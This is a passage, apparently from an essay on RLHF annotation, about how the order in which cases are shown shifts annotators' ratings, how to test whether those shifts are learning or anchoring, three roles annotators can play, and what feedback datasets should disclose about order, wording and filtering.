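| Each order group discusses the cases separately, then rates them again | The groups reach similar averages | The groups stay apart |
| Researchers explain the order effect and invite people to revise | People keep their rating and give a reason that persuades the other group | They revise it, or their reason persuades nobody |

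Each test could mislead. People may repeat an earlier rating because they remember it or want to seem consistent. Discussion can produce agreement through social pressure, so the two groups should talk separately. If they still agree, it can't be because one group pressured the other. Willingness to defend a rating is weak evidence, since participants in Wu's experiment defended choices they had not made. The last test is therefore whether the reason for a rating persuades people who saw the other order.

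The results may well be mixed. If the rating for Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 right after Push but was 3.6 a month later, some of the shift might be learning and the rest anchoring. A developer could then reasonably keep the part that lasted.

Which shifts to keep also depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which have different implications for order effects:

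- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own views to new cases. A shift is an error if it takes annotators further from what the designers would say, and the designers can check this against their own labels.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help establish a fact, such as whether a response is harmful, or show what the community thinks. Learning from earlier cases is welcome when the aim is to establish whether something is harmful. But opinions that people form during a long series of cases may not represent what the community currently thinks, so first judgments are probably better for that purpose.
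- **Authority.** Annotators act as a small legislature with some right to decide how the system behaves. Changing their minds through deliberation is legitimate, but a developer who chose the order to get a particular verdict would undermine that authority.

The role also affects which wordings a developer can pool. Coyne's example of a question that suits extension is "Which best fits company policy?" Asking whether most people would find a response offensive suits evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it suits authority. Someone could answer each question differently without contradicting themselves, so averaging the answers would mix three questions rather than remove a framing effect.

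### What a dataset should disclose

Outsiders can't judge these choices unless developers publish them. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting human feedback is partly survey research, because developers elicit, filter and combine people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a system may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including those for whether questions measure what they should and which population the answers represent. After examining OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose views a deployed system reflects.

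For order and wording, useful disclosure would include:

- the exact question, instructions, definitions and examples, with the dates of any changes
- the screen layout and answer format, including whether ties were possible and whether any answer skipped a later question
- an anonymous code for each annotator, with the session and place in the sequence for every item
- which response came first in each comparison, and how the developer chose the order
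- repeated items, and how often people changed their answers to them
- the labels before filtering, and the rules for removing annotators or items
- for model judges, the model version, full prompt and reasoning setting, and whether each item had its own conversation
- for a constitution, the order of the cases or statements, the extraction prompts and any later edits to the wording

Most of this already exists in a developer's records and only needs publishing. Only repeated items and alternative wordings require extra labels. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that checking everything would be expensive, but expect even a small set of repeated items to help. For example, 500 repeats would add 5% to the cost of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. If people changed 14% of their answers on the repeats, the margin of error on that rate would be about three percentage points.

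Detailed records could identify individual workers, especially if they include exact times. Publishing each item's place in the sequence instead of its exact time would reduce this risk. Other researchers could still train a reward model on first judgments alone and compare it with the developer's.
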